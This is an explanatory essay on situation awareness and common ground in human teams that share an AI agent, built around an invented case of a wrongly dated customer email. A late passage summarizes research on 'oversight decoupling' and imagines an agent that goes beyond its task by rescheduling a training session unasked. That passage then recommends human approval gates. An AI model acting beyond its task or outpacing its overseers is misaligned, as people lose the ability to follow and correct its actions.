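# Shared situation awareness and common ground between human teams and AI agents

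## What must a team and its AI agent know about each other?

People who work together need a shared understanding of what the job is, who does which part, what the group has decided and what has changed since. Two research traditions study how teams keep that knowledge aligned. In human factors, the study of people at work with machines, the central concept is situation awareness, which researchers developed for pilots, control-room operators and military crews. In the psychology of language, it is common ground, the knowledge that partners in a conversation share and assume they share. Both ideas predate AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as search, code and messaging. Teams now give agents work that depends on what colleagues decided an hour ago, so a person or a system has to tell the agent about those decisions.

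### A launch date that moves

In an invented case, a product lead, an engineer, a lawyer and a support manager share one agent that helps them prepare a launch on the 10th. The agent works in their chat channel and can open their project folder and email their customers. The support manager, who expects a rush of questions, asks it to email all customers on the 5th to tell them the launch date. The lawyer approves the wording without learning when the email will go out.

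On the 3rd, the product lead, the engineer and the lawyer meet. The engineer has found a fault in the payment system, so they move the launch from the 10th to the 17th. The engineer puts the meeting notes in the project folder, and the product lead wrongly assumes that the agent reads new notes automatically. The support manager, who missed the meeting, reads the notes that evening and assumes that the product lead has told the agent. Nobody tells the agent, so on the 5th it tells every customer that the product launches on the 10th.

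Several different pieces of knowledge, in the right place, would have stopped that email.

| Kind of knowledge | What the people needed to know about the agent | What the agent needed from the people |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | It had written a customer email and put it in a queue | Three of them had met on the 3rd and left notes |
| Present state | The queued email still gave the 10th, and there was time to stop it | The payment system had a fault |
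| Plans | It would send the email on the 5th | They now meant to launch on the 17th |
| Roles | It did not check new meeting notes, so a person had to pass on the date | The product lead sets the date; the support manager answers for customer messages |
| Decisions | It took the lawyer's approval of the wording as permission to send | The new date was settled, no longer a proposal |
| Changes | It had received no news of the project since the request | The 17th had replaced the 10th, so any text with the old date was wrong |

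Researchers who list these needs in general terms include similar items. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) say that users must communicate their goals, preferences and feedback to an agent, and need to learn what it can do, what it is doing, what it is about to do, whether it reached the goal and what side effects it caused. That list covers a user and an agent. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) consider groups, and add who has the authority to decide, how one member's task depends on another's, and whether a recorded goal or plan is still current. The problems with the launch all involved these additions, even though the agent had a clear goal, a clear preference about wording and a record of the date that was accurate on the day of the request.

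Researchers disagree about whether the agent counts as a member of the team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that the word "teammate" misleads users and that designers should think instead of "supertools" under human control. A US National Academies committee kept the word in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) because team members depend on one another in a way that a soldier and a map do not, but it denied that using the word makes people and machines equal in responsibility or authority. The launch team's problem is the same under either description, because the support manager's week depends on the agent's email, and the email depends on what the meeting decided.

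### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, say to search a folder or send a message, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Bansal and colleagues describe tools as the agent's sensors, which bring in information about the world, and effectors, which change it. On the 5th, the launch agent used its email tool and had no instruction to look in the folder first.

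The model itself retains nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI describes each request as independent and stateless in its developer documentation, so developers have to resend any earlier messages they want the model to take into account. OpenAI's servers can store a conversation and do this automatically, but the model still processes the earlier text again at every turn, and OpenAI charges for it each time.

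A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the input, the model's output and its intermediate reasoning all count towards the limit. Several of Anthropic's models now have windows of a million tokens. According to Anthropic, the window of its coding agent, Claude Code, holds all the information Claude has about a session: the instructions, the files it has read, its own responses, and some material that the user never sees on screen.

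A session is one continuous run of an agent. When a new session starts, the context window is empty except for what the software loads into it. Training gave the model broad knowledge of product launches and customer emails but none of these four people, and working with them does not change the model. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison of this situation to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

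The usual remedy is persistent memory, meaning notes or records that an agent can read again in later sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts every session by loading instruction files that people write and notes that Claude has written for itself from their corrections. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from. These memories are kept outside the model, so they have an effect only once the software or the agent loads them into the context window. They also have to be right, because errors persist too. If the launch agent had recorded the date as the 10th in its first session, that wrong date would carry over into every later one.

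Loading everything the team has ever written doesn't solve the problem, even with a million tokens of context. Anthropic's engineers describe a finite "attention budget", meaning that a model tends to become gradually less precise at finding a particular item as the context grows. They advise developers to look for the smallest set of tokens that will do the job. Information can also be lost in long sessions. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's context window is nearly full, the software replaces the conversation with a summary and then re-reads up to five of the most recently changed files. If the product lead had mentioned the new date in passing early in a long session, the agent would have retained it only if the summary included it.

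### What it means to say that an agent knows something

The word "know" needs a working definition when applied to software. Lindley and colleagues use "understand" operationally, to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying human-like comprehension. Bansal and colleagues add the same caveat about "common ground", by which they mean a working alignment between user and agent.

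"The agent knows" has that operational sense here. An agent knows the launch date if it can retrieve it when it matters and act on it. Permission to open a folder is not enough. The launch agent had permission to open the notes, but nothing in its instructions would have led it to read them before it sent the email, so it did not know about the 17th.

### Situation awareness, common ground and shared mental models

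The National Academies' report defines all three terms in a glossary, and the launch case helps to tell them apart.

In 1988, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The support manager saw the new date in the notes and understood that an email with the old one would be wrong, but failed at projection by expecting a corrected email to go out. The agent failed at perception because the new date never entered its context window. The product lead and the engineer had an accurate picture of the launch but were unaware of the email. One person can have situation awareness alone, but Endsley's theory of teams also covers what each member needs for their own responsibilities.

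Common ground, which the glossary describes as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need in order to act interdependently, takes at least two parties. After the meeting on the 3rd, the new date is common ground for the three who were there, because each heard it and saw the others hear it. The support manager also knows the date, but the product lead has no sign of that and so cannot count on the support manager to act on it. Psychologists call closing such gaps "grounding", and Herbert Clark's account of conversation describes how people do it.

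A shared mental model is a consistent understanding, across a team, of the equipment, the task, the division of labour and one another's habits. It changes more slowly than the current situation does. In the launch team, the product lead believed that the agent routinely read new notes, while the support manager believed that the product lead passed on every change of date. Their mental models were both wrong and did not match. If all four had known that the agent acts on the date in its instructions until somebody changes it, one of them would probably have changed it.

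A team can have one of these without the others. If the payment fault had already made the 10th impossible but the engineer had not yet found it, all four people would have had perfect common ground about the date but poor situation awareness. Lindley and colleagues point out that members with a shared mental model may know different things and even disagree, provided they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. The lawyer, for example, does not need to understand the payment system. In practice, authors use the terms more loosely than this, and the glossary's entry on common ground lists the other two as related ideas.

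### Why access is not enough

On the evening of the 3rd, all five members of the launch team, including the agent, had access to the new date. Four of them knew it, but it was common ground for only three, who each knew that the other two knew it as well. A shared folder gives everyone access to information, but the team still has to make sure that its members know the information and know who else knows it.

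Lindley and colleagues saw the same gap when they followed four members of a small scientific team spread over several sites. The team kept its slides, notes, specifications and data definitions in one repository for both people and agents. Team members did not necessarily check it for updates, nothing in it flagged changes, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it was relevant. The team also let the agent put structured questions to the group one at a time, and one question got three different answers from three people. The team reached agreement by talking such differences through, but much of that discussion took place outside what they typed to the agent and never entered its context.

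The researchers' own workspace had a problem even closer to the launch case. The agents had access to transcripts of 186 meetings, but they first consulted the files where the team had recorded its goals and specifications. The team often left those files unchanged as its thinking developed in the meetings. Lindley and colleagues present these small qualitative cases, one of them about the researchers themselves, as illustrations. The cases show that the gap occurs even among people who are working hard to avoid it, but not how often it occurs elsewhere.

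Posting the new date in the channel would have helped the launch team, but it would not have shown whether the agent had used it. Bansal and colleagues argue that common ground requires a check as well as a message, because an agent may misread or ignore what a user tells it. If the agent had replied that the queued email now gave the 17th, and the product lead had opened the email and confirmed this, the lead would have had good reason to rely on it.

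### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently an agent usually worked for one person. When the messaging company Slack launched a product in August 2026 that puts coding agents into shared channels, part of its pitch was that most such work still happened between one person and one agent, where nobody else could see it (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). Other companies had already announced agents for teams. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) offered agents that a whole team can use in ChatGPT or Slack, because much important work depends on shared context, handoffs and decisions across teams. In June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) introduced a single Claude that everyone in a Slack channel can use. By the end of September, OpenAI also had a shared hub for projects and personal agents (Holt, 2026,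 *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). These announcements show when an ordinary office could start working this way, but they are poor evidence of how many teams do.

Moving an agent into a shared channel changes who keeps it informed. A person who works alone with an agent gives it all the team's news, and is likely to notice an outdated date because the agent's work comes back to them. When four people share an agent, each may assume that someone else has passed on the news, and the agent's work may go straight to customers.

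## What does team situation awareness mean when one member is an AI agent?

Endsley turned the 1988 definition of situation awareness into a full theory in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). The theory treats the three parts of that definition as levels, with perception as Level 1, comprehension as Level 2 and projection as Level 3. Comprehension means relating the facts to one's own goals. Deciding and acting come afterwards as separate steps, so someone can understand a situation well and still choose badly.

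The levels matter in a team because the same fact has different consequences for different jobs. Everyone in the launch team needs to perceive that the launch has moved to the 17th. For the engineer, the new date means another week to repair the payment system. For the lawyer, it means the approved wording now contains a false statement. For the agent, it means the queued email is wrong and customers will turn up a week early unless somebody changes it.

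### Team awareness and shared awareness

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. The National Academies committee notes that a team falls short if the member who needs a piece of information lacks it, even if other members have it. Endsley and Jones (2001) define shared situation awareness more narrowly, as the degree to which members have the same picture of what more than one of them needs to know.

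| Fact | Who needs it for their own job | Who had it on the evening of the 3rd |
|---|---|---|
| The launch has moved to the 17th | All four people and the agent | All four people |
| An email giving the 10th goes out on the 5th | Product lead, lawyer, support manager, agent | Support manager, agent |
| The technical cause of the payment fault | Engineer | Engineer |
| How many support staff work on launch day | Support manager | Support manager |

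Shared awareness concerns only the top two rows. The support manager doesn't need the technical cause of the fault, and sending it to everyone would just give them more to read. The top two rows contain three gaps. The agent lacked the new date, and neither the product lead nor the lawyer knew when the email would go out. Filling any one of these gaps would probably have stopped the email. The lawyer, for instance, was at the meeting on the 3rd and would have had good reason to object to an email due two days later with the old date in it.

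Team members can all share the same mistake, so researchers check their answers against the facts as well as against each other.

### Two rival accounts

Endsley's theory places awareness in individuals and builds the team's awareness from theirs. In 2006 Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed an alternative, distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and artefacts, including documents, displays and software. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main differences. In the distributed account, members with different subtasks need compatible but not necessarily identical views of the situation. They keep these views compatible through transactions, in which one member passes on information in a form the next can use.

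This theory suits a team with an agent because it doesn't require every part of the system to have a human mind. In the launch case, the system contained the new date once the engineer saved the notes, but no transaction passed it from the folder to the agent. One objection is that a system can hardly be aware of a date while it is sending customers a different one. Stanton and colleagues can answer this because they define awareness as knowledge that is active for a specific task, and the date in the folder was not active for sending the email. But that answer brings back Endsley's question of which member needs which fact.

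Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues moved further from the individual in their 2013 account of interactive team cognition. They treat a team's cognition as an activity and study it in the members' interactions. A team can cope without anyone having the full picture if the right people talk to each other, and it can fail to coordinate even if every member would pass a quiz on the situation. On this account, the important facts about the launch are that the engineer filed the notes without sending a message and that nobody asked who would tell the agent.

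Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) to critics, some of whom had read the three levels as a fixed sequence. Gao and colleagues report that Endsley answered that awareness builds from the lower levels to the higher ones but not in a strict order, because a person's expectations also direct what they look for. For example, a support manager who expects the email to be wrong will check the queue. Endsley also rejected the idea that awareness is confined to working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. For teams, Endsley's 2001 model with Jones already included shared displays, communication and team processes, although Gao and colleagues complain that it still explains little about how awareness develops over time.

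The accounts disagree about where awareness resides, but for a team with an agent, the more useful difference is what researchers would measure under each. A follower of Endsley would question all five members and compare their answers with what their jobs require. Someone studying distributed awareness would trace the new date from the meeting to the notes to the folder and find where it stopped. A researcher in Cooke's tradition would change the date on purpose and watch what the team did.

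### Two ways to measure a team's awareness

Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher first works out what each role needs to perceive, understand and project, and turns those needs into questions. The participants then work in a realistic simulation, which the researcher freezes at moments they cannot predict. The screens go blank, the participants answer questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. The researcher can mark each answer right or wrong by checking it against the simulator's record. To measure shared awareness, the researcher compares team members' answers to the questions that concern more than one of them.

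*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) used SAGAT with sixteen air traffic controllers. The questions covered each aircraft's position, type and heading, the next point on its route, whether it was following its clearance and whether it was keeping a safe distance from others. In a comparable test on the 4th, everyone on the launch team would say which date customers will read in the next email and who will correct it if it is wrong.

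Researchers disagree about how well situation awareness scores predict performance. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. Critics have since objected that the analysis kept only positive, statistically significant correlations. Selecting results this way inflates the average effect, and the analysis can't show how often the measure fails to predict performance.

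Gorman, Cooke and colleagues developed a different test, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). The researcher designs a "roadblock", an unexpected event that no member can deal with alone, such as a failed radio link between two crew members. Observers then record who notices the event directly, who tells whom, who acts with whom, and whether the team gets past the roadblock. To score well, the right people must find out and act in time, but not everyone has to notice the event or be told about it.

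For the launch team, the roadblock is the change of date. Three people learn of it directly, a fourth reads about it, nobody tells the agent, and the email goes out unchanged. CAST would show exactly where communication failed. It would not show that the product lead believed the agent read new notes automatically, but a SAGAT question could have revealed this. One roadblock is also a small sample of a team's behaviour, so a researcher would need several roadblocks of different kinds.

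### What would count as the agent's own score

An agent is easier to test than a person in one respect. A researcher can pause it between two tool calls, copy the session and question the copy without affecting the original run. Questioning a person can affect the rest of the test, because someone asked about a launch date, for example, will keep thinking about it.

Asking a copy of the agent a question can prompt it to look for the answer. If the copy still has its tools and a researcher asks it for the launch date, it may search the folder, find the notes and answer correctly, even though the original would have sent the email without looking. If the researcher removes the tools, the test covers only what is already in the context window, and the agent gets no credit for anything it would have looked up in time. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the agent would have connected the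 new date with the queued email.

The fairer score is based on what the agent does when nobody is questioning it. For perception, the test is whether it retrieved the new date before the 5th. For comprehension, the test is whether it treated the queued email as out of date, and for projection, whether it held the email or warned the support manager before customers could be misled. The score would apply only to the agent as this team had set it up, since a different instruction or a notification from the folder could change the result even with the same model.

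Lou, Lu and colleagues propose measuring the agent's side more directly in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026). They define an AI system's situation awareness as its encoding of cues from the task and the people, its model of the task and of what people intend, and its projections of what will happen. They suggest that systems produce structured records of all three, which researchers could compare with what people think. Their most useful new term is "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an AI system expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. Researchers could easily try a crude version by asking the support manager and a copy of the agent, separately, what will happen on the 5th, and then comparing both answers with what happens.

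The obstacle, as Lou and colleagues acknowledge, is that many large models do not expose their internal representations in a form people can readily interpret. A record the agent writes about itself is easier to obtain, but it may be inaccurate, so somebody has to check it against the agent's actions.

### People who fall out of the loop

Giving work to a machine can reduce what people know about that work. As a result, operators who have been supervising automation are slow or clumsy when they have to take over after it fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

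In 1995, Endsley and Kiris ran a navigation experiment in which an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from coded rules, made some or all of the decisions. They varied how much control the operator kept, then made the expert system fail and measured how long people took to make decisions without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since choosing a route requires more thought about the roads than approving one.

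Later experiments complicated the advice to keep people involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people do a control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. Performance benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked, and people recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Situation awareness was higher when the machine chose between options. The effect therefore depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies of this trade-off as somewhat mixed.

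In an air traffic study, Willems and Heiney gave controllers paper flight strips, electronic strips that flagged conflicts, or a fuller tool that also let them test plans. They concluded that awareness fell as automation or traffic increased, but they also reported that it was lower with limited automation than with full automation or none. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers better with more automation. A team can therefore perform better with less awareness, as long as the automation keeps working.

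Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical about the whole approach. They say that human factors models did little to predict operators' performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, such as running an industrial plant. That is a serious objection to applying a laboratory result to an office.

None of this research involved language model agents, and the conditions differ in ways that could make the problem worse. Participants in the navigation study sat in front of the task while the expert system worked, whereas the support manager asked for the email days before it went out and had other work in between. But an office team often has hours to recover, while a pilot has seconds. The passive-processing explanation still seems plausible for agents, so a support manager who only approves a finished email will probably know less about it than one who had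 to choose the date and the recipients.

The agent can also be out of the loop on the launch because the people held a meeting without it, rather than because it stopped paying attention.

### Frameworks that include the agent's awareness

In Endsley's 1995 theory, the team members were people and the machines were part of their situation. By 2022, the National Academies committee wanted people and AI systems each to maintain an up-to-date picture of the task, their teammates and themselves. For an AI system, self-awareness here means keeping track of its own performance and limits, not being conscious. The committee also treated the division of labour, previously treated as stable background, as part of the changing situation, because a person and an AI system may swap tasks during the work. It left open whether an AI system's awareness of its human teammates improves coordination.

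Gao and colleagues tried to fit these parts into one framework, Agent Teaming Situation Awareness, in which people keep the final decision. Each person and each AI system has the same cycle, in which a mental model guides action, action changes or samples the world, and the resulting information revises the mental model. The team has a similar, larger cycle, with "teaming understanding" in place of the mental model and "teaming control" in place of individual action. A "transactive part", adapted from distributed situation awareness, connects the two cycles by carrying information and control between each member and the team.

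In the launch case, the new date was in the world and in four people's mental models, but it never passed through the framework's transactive part to the agent. The framework also treats situation awareness as the active portion of a larger store of knowledge, a point that *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) repeats. For a current agent, the nearest equivalent of the active portion is the context window, and the larger store is everything in the folder and in persistent memory. This comparison explains how an agent can have a fact stored and still act without using it.

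But the framework is a conceptual proposal without experimental support, and one of its assumptions now looks outdated. Gao and colleagues suggest that AI can treat all information equally, while people have limited attention. Language models have limited attention too, so an agent can miss the new date even when somebody has told it. They also write that team performance will not suffer as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain good. Without an independent measure of those two, it is hard to see what result could disprove this claim.

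Endsley's extension, *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), keeps the three levels and focuses on what people need from the AI system. It distinguishes transparency, which helps people follow what a system is doing now and will do next, from explainability, which helps them build a mental model of how it generally behaves. A notice that the agent will email customers on the 5th is an example of transparency. An example of explainability is telling the product lead that the agent acts on the date in its instructions until somebody changes that date, which would have corrected the lead's mental model and helped again at the next launch.

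### Can a team keep its awareness by updating it?

All these accounts rely on correction, in which members notice that their pictures of the situation differ, talk, and end up closer together. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025), an earlier review by Lou and colleagues, also relies on it, with continuous feedback loops keeping shared awareness adapted to changing circumstances. By March 2026 the same four researchers doubted that this would work with agents. They argue that updating brings people and machines together only if what they are trying to understand is reasonably bounded, and that agents are open-ended in what they do, what they produce and what governs their behaviour.

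The paper describes several ways updating can go wrong. An agent may revise its plan faster than people can follow, so they are always correcting an earlier version. Its early steps may commit the team to a course before anybody has examined it. A plausible draft may anchor people's thinking, so their feedback reflects the agent's earlier output and each round of correction confirms the mistake. The agent's model, instructions or memory may also change between sessions, so what people have learned about it no longer applies. In the worst case, people and agent agree about the state of the task, but the people have lost control of how the agent is pursuing it. The paper calls this "oversight decoupling".

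The launch case doesn't support this argument, because nobody updated the agent and Endsley's theory explains the failure. In a harder version of the case, the product lead does tell the agent about the 17th. The agent corrects the email, then notices that a customer training session is booked for the 9th, moves it to the 16th and writes to the trainers. By ten past twelve, the product lead's understanding of the situation, which was accurate at noon, is out of date.

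Even so, this seems to call for faster updating, and it doesn't show that updating makes things worse. Endsley wrote her theory for dynamic systems, and pilots and controllers also face situations that change by the minute. Human colleagues revise plans without telling anyone. The paper argues that shared norms and accountability restrain people in ways that they don't restrain an agent. That is reasonable, although a company can also restrict an agent's permissions more tightly than it would an employee's. Change between sessions is the more distinctive problem, because a software update can alter an agent's abilities without any sign of the change, which rarely happens with a human colleague.

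The evidence is thin, since the 2026 paper is a commentary with no new data. It deals with one person and one agent and leaves larger teams to future work. It cites research showing that algorithmic advice can anchor people's judgement even when they have the chance to correct it, which supports one step in the argument. But it lists as an open question whether repeated correction makes a person's and an agent's understanding diverge further over weeks of work. A researcher could test this by asking people to predict an agent's next actions before and after each round of feedback. Predictions that improved over many sessions would support the older theory, while predictions that got worse, or improved only until the agent's model changed, would support Lou and colleagues.

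Oversight decoupling is partly a new name for an existing problem, since a person who cannot predict what an agent will do next lacks Level 3 awareness of it. The paper's argument that awareness is no substitute for authority is stronger, because somebody who watches the wrong email go out is fully aware of it but cannot stop it. The paper therefore recommends that an agent should need fresh human approval before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. An email to every customer is close to irreversible, and a request for approval on the morning of the 5th would have shown the old date to somebody who knew the new one.

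## How do people establish common ground, and which of those steps can an agent take?

By the evening of the 3rd, all four people on the launch team knew the new date, but only three could count on one another to act on it. Herbert Clark explains such differences by looking at what evidence each person has for what they know, and whether that evidence also shows who else knows it.

### A definition without an endless chain

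Clark's *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language* (1996), takes its definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition p is common ground for the members of a community C if and only if some basis b meets three conditions:

1. every member of C has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to every member that all of them have information that b holds;
3. b indicates to every member that p.

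"Has information" is deliberately loose and covers knowing, believing, assuming and seeing. A community can be as small as two people.

For the three people at the meeting, the basis is the meeting. Each knows that it took place, could see that the other two were there, and heard that the launch had moved to the 17th. The support manager's only basis is the notes. Even if all four people know that the notes exist, a file in a folder doesn't show who has opened it, so the second condition fails. The agent fails the first condition because nothing about the notes had entered its context window.

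A more familiar definition is that I know the date, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on endlessly. Clark rejects this as a description of anyone's mind because it would require infinite mental capacity. Even if the three people at the meeting stopped at the fourth level, they would have to track 120 separate propositions. With a shared basis, they need only the three conditions. The higher levels still follow logically, but Lewis called them "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

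Clark adds that everyone must rely on the same basis. In one of his examples, a father and son each believe they have an understanding that the father will be home at six. They do agree, but neither has good reason to think so, because each is relying on a note he left that the other never read.

A team with an agent can easily end up in the same position. Suppose the product lead corrects the launch date to the 17th in a planning file that the agent doesn't read, and the support manager separately tells the agent the new date. The agent's emails now have the right date, so the product lead concludes that editing the file works. The next time the launch date changes, the lead edits the file again, and the agent keeps using the 17th.

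### Shared communities and shared experience

Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as a profession, a language or an employer. Clark calls this communal common ground and distinguishes it from personal common ground, which comes from people's experiences with each other. Two lawyers who have never met can both take contract law for granted. The launch team's lawyer and engineer can't assume they both know contract law, but they can both refer to what happened at the meeting on the 3rd.

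People are good at judging what members of a community know. Clark reports a study in which Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss asked Columbia University students how many of their fellow students could identify various public figures. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the actual numbers. But the students overestimated how many others knew what they themselves knew. Those who could name General Alexander Haig from a picture thought he was much easier to identify than the other students did.

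These judgements are less reliable when people make them about an agent. In training, a model learns much of what lawyers and engineers take for granted, so it can write like an insider in either profession. A human colleague who wrote like that would probably also know who sets the launch date and where the meeting notes go. The agent knows neither unless somebody has given it the information, and people can't tell this from its fluent writing. The product lead, who knows that notes go in the folder, may well overestimate how obvious this is to the agent.

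Personal common ground with an agent lasts into the next session only as far as somebody or something has written it down.

### Grounding step by step

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people add to their common ground as they talk. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. A contribution needs both phases. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not managed to ask his question until she understood it.

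A partner may have failed to notice the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. People don't simply assume understanding when nobody complains. They look for positive evidence, which usually takes one of three forms:

- an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question
- continued attention

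A relevant reply is especially informative because it shows what the partner took the utterance to mean. If every "yes" needed a "yes" in return, no exchange could finish. A relevant reply avoids this problem because it accepts the question and moves the conversation on at the same time.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that the speaker and partners mutually believe the partners have understood well enough for current purposes. A nod may be enough for gossip, but people want more for a telephone number. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back over 70% of the time. A date that is about to go to every customer needs the same care.

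In conversation, people try to minimize the total work that the speaker and listener do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers often start with a rough description and let the listener help fix it, since composing a perfect one alone might take longer.

An agent can present information, acknowledge messages, answer questions and ask for clarification, but its acknowledgements are weaker evidence than a person's. A colleague's "got it" at least suggests that they were listening, whereas a model can produce the same words without using the information later. A model can also write a page in seconds that takes a person minutes to read, so keeping the joint effort low means keeping the agent's messages short.

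### How pairs settle on names

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied grounding with eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the students in each pair, who each had the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, abstract shapes built from seven pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with a new order each time.

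One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The share of exchanges in which the director named a figure and the matcher accepted it without further discussion rose from 18% to 84%.

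Part of the saving in words could have come from elimination, since a director needs fewer words to pick out a figure when few remain. This happened in the first round, when descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position filled. In the sixth round they shortened by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By then the pairs were relying on names they had already agreed on. Eight pairs is a small sample, but Krauss and Weinheimer had found the same shortening two decades earlier, and only when listeners could respond.

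People build common ground by taking part in a conversation as well as by hearing it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that speakers referred to figures less efficiently with a new partner who had seen the figures and heard the earlier conversation than with a partner who had taken part in it. An agent that joins a channel and loads its history is in a similar position to the new partner. Its context window contains every use of "the launch email", but nobody has checked which of several drafts it takes the phrase to mean.

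### What is cheap and expensive in each medium

Clark and Brennan identify eight properties of a medium that affect grounding. They were writing about telephones, letters and early email, but the properties also help compare three settings where people now interact with agents. One is code review, in which colleagues comment on a proposed software change before accepting it.

| Property | Private chat | Team channel | Code review |
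|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both are in the same physical surroundings | No | No | No, though both can refer to the same lines of code |
| Visibility: they can see each other | No | No | No |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Only in voice mode | No | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive roughly as the sender produces them | Usually | Sometimes; people may read them hours later | Rarely |
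| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Rarely | Partly; people can post while the agent works | Rarely |
| Sequentiality: their turns stay in order | Yes | Often not; other people's messages come between | Mostly, within one thread of comments |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back to earlier messages | Yes, but the agent only if they are in its context window or it retrieves them | Same as private chat | Same, with the code alongside |
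| Revisability: the sender can revise a message before sending it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of grounding take more effort. In private chat, a person has to type each message and can't show something just by pointing to it, as they could with a colleague across a desk. Requests are also harder to formulate, because the person has to spell out background that a colleague would have. Repairs are still easy, because the next message can correct the last one.

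In a team channel, it is harder to get a partner to notice a message and accept that it is meant for them, which Clark and Brennan call a start-up cost. If the product lead posts that the launch is now on the 17th, an agent that responds only when named will do nothing. Understanding costs are higher too, because a reply may come ten messages after the question. Mistakes also do more harm, since several colleagues may act on a wrong message before anyone corrects it.

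In code review, pointing to something is easy because a reviewer can attach a comment to a line. But each change of speaker takes time and effort, because the reviewer has to wait for a new version and read it. Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more in each turn when changing speakers is harder. A reviewer therefore has reason to save up comments, and an agent has reason to make many changes at once. A misreading of the first comment can then spread through the whole revision before anyone sees it.

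People sometimes avoid a laborious repair by switching media. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man who emails a friend to arrange to meet at a restaurant and may telephone if he gets no reply. An agent can do the same only if somebody has given it a second way to reach people.

### The basic compact

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extend Clark's account from conversation to teamwork. They argue that people who work together enter a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. Each member compromises on some immediate goals for the sake of the joint activity, tries to detect and repair any loss of common ground, and tells the others if they drop out.

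Klein and colleagues give the example of a two-car convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts because she knows he is behind her. If a third person made the arrangement, Bob may not be sure that Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave. They conclude that a basic compact is hard to arrange by proxy. In the launch team, the product lead was relying on an arrangement with the agent that nobody had made, since only the support manager had asked the agent to do anything about the email.

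The compact also commits members to interpredictability, which means acting predictably and being able to predict the others. Most of what Bansal and colleagues say an agent should communicate, such as what it is doing and about to do, helps people predict it. Klein and colleagues point out that people often predict teammates by imagining what they themselves would do, which seldom works for machines. They also note that making an agent more adaptable makes it less predictable. One remedy they describe is a policy, a limit that software outside the agent enforces so that a faulty agent can't exempt itself. For the launch agent, a policy could block any customer email whose date differs from the one in the project folder.

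In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or expected automation could enter fully into such a compact. Their example was a navigation service that could find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows. That example is now dated, since a language model can ask which roads the traveller knows. The duty to announce one's departure is harder for an agent to meet on its own, because an agent whose session has crashed can't tell anyone. The software around it has to send the message.

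### When silence looks like confirmation

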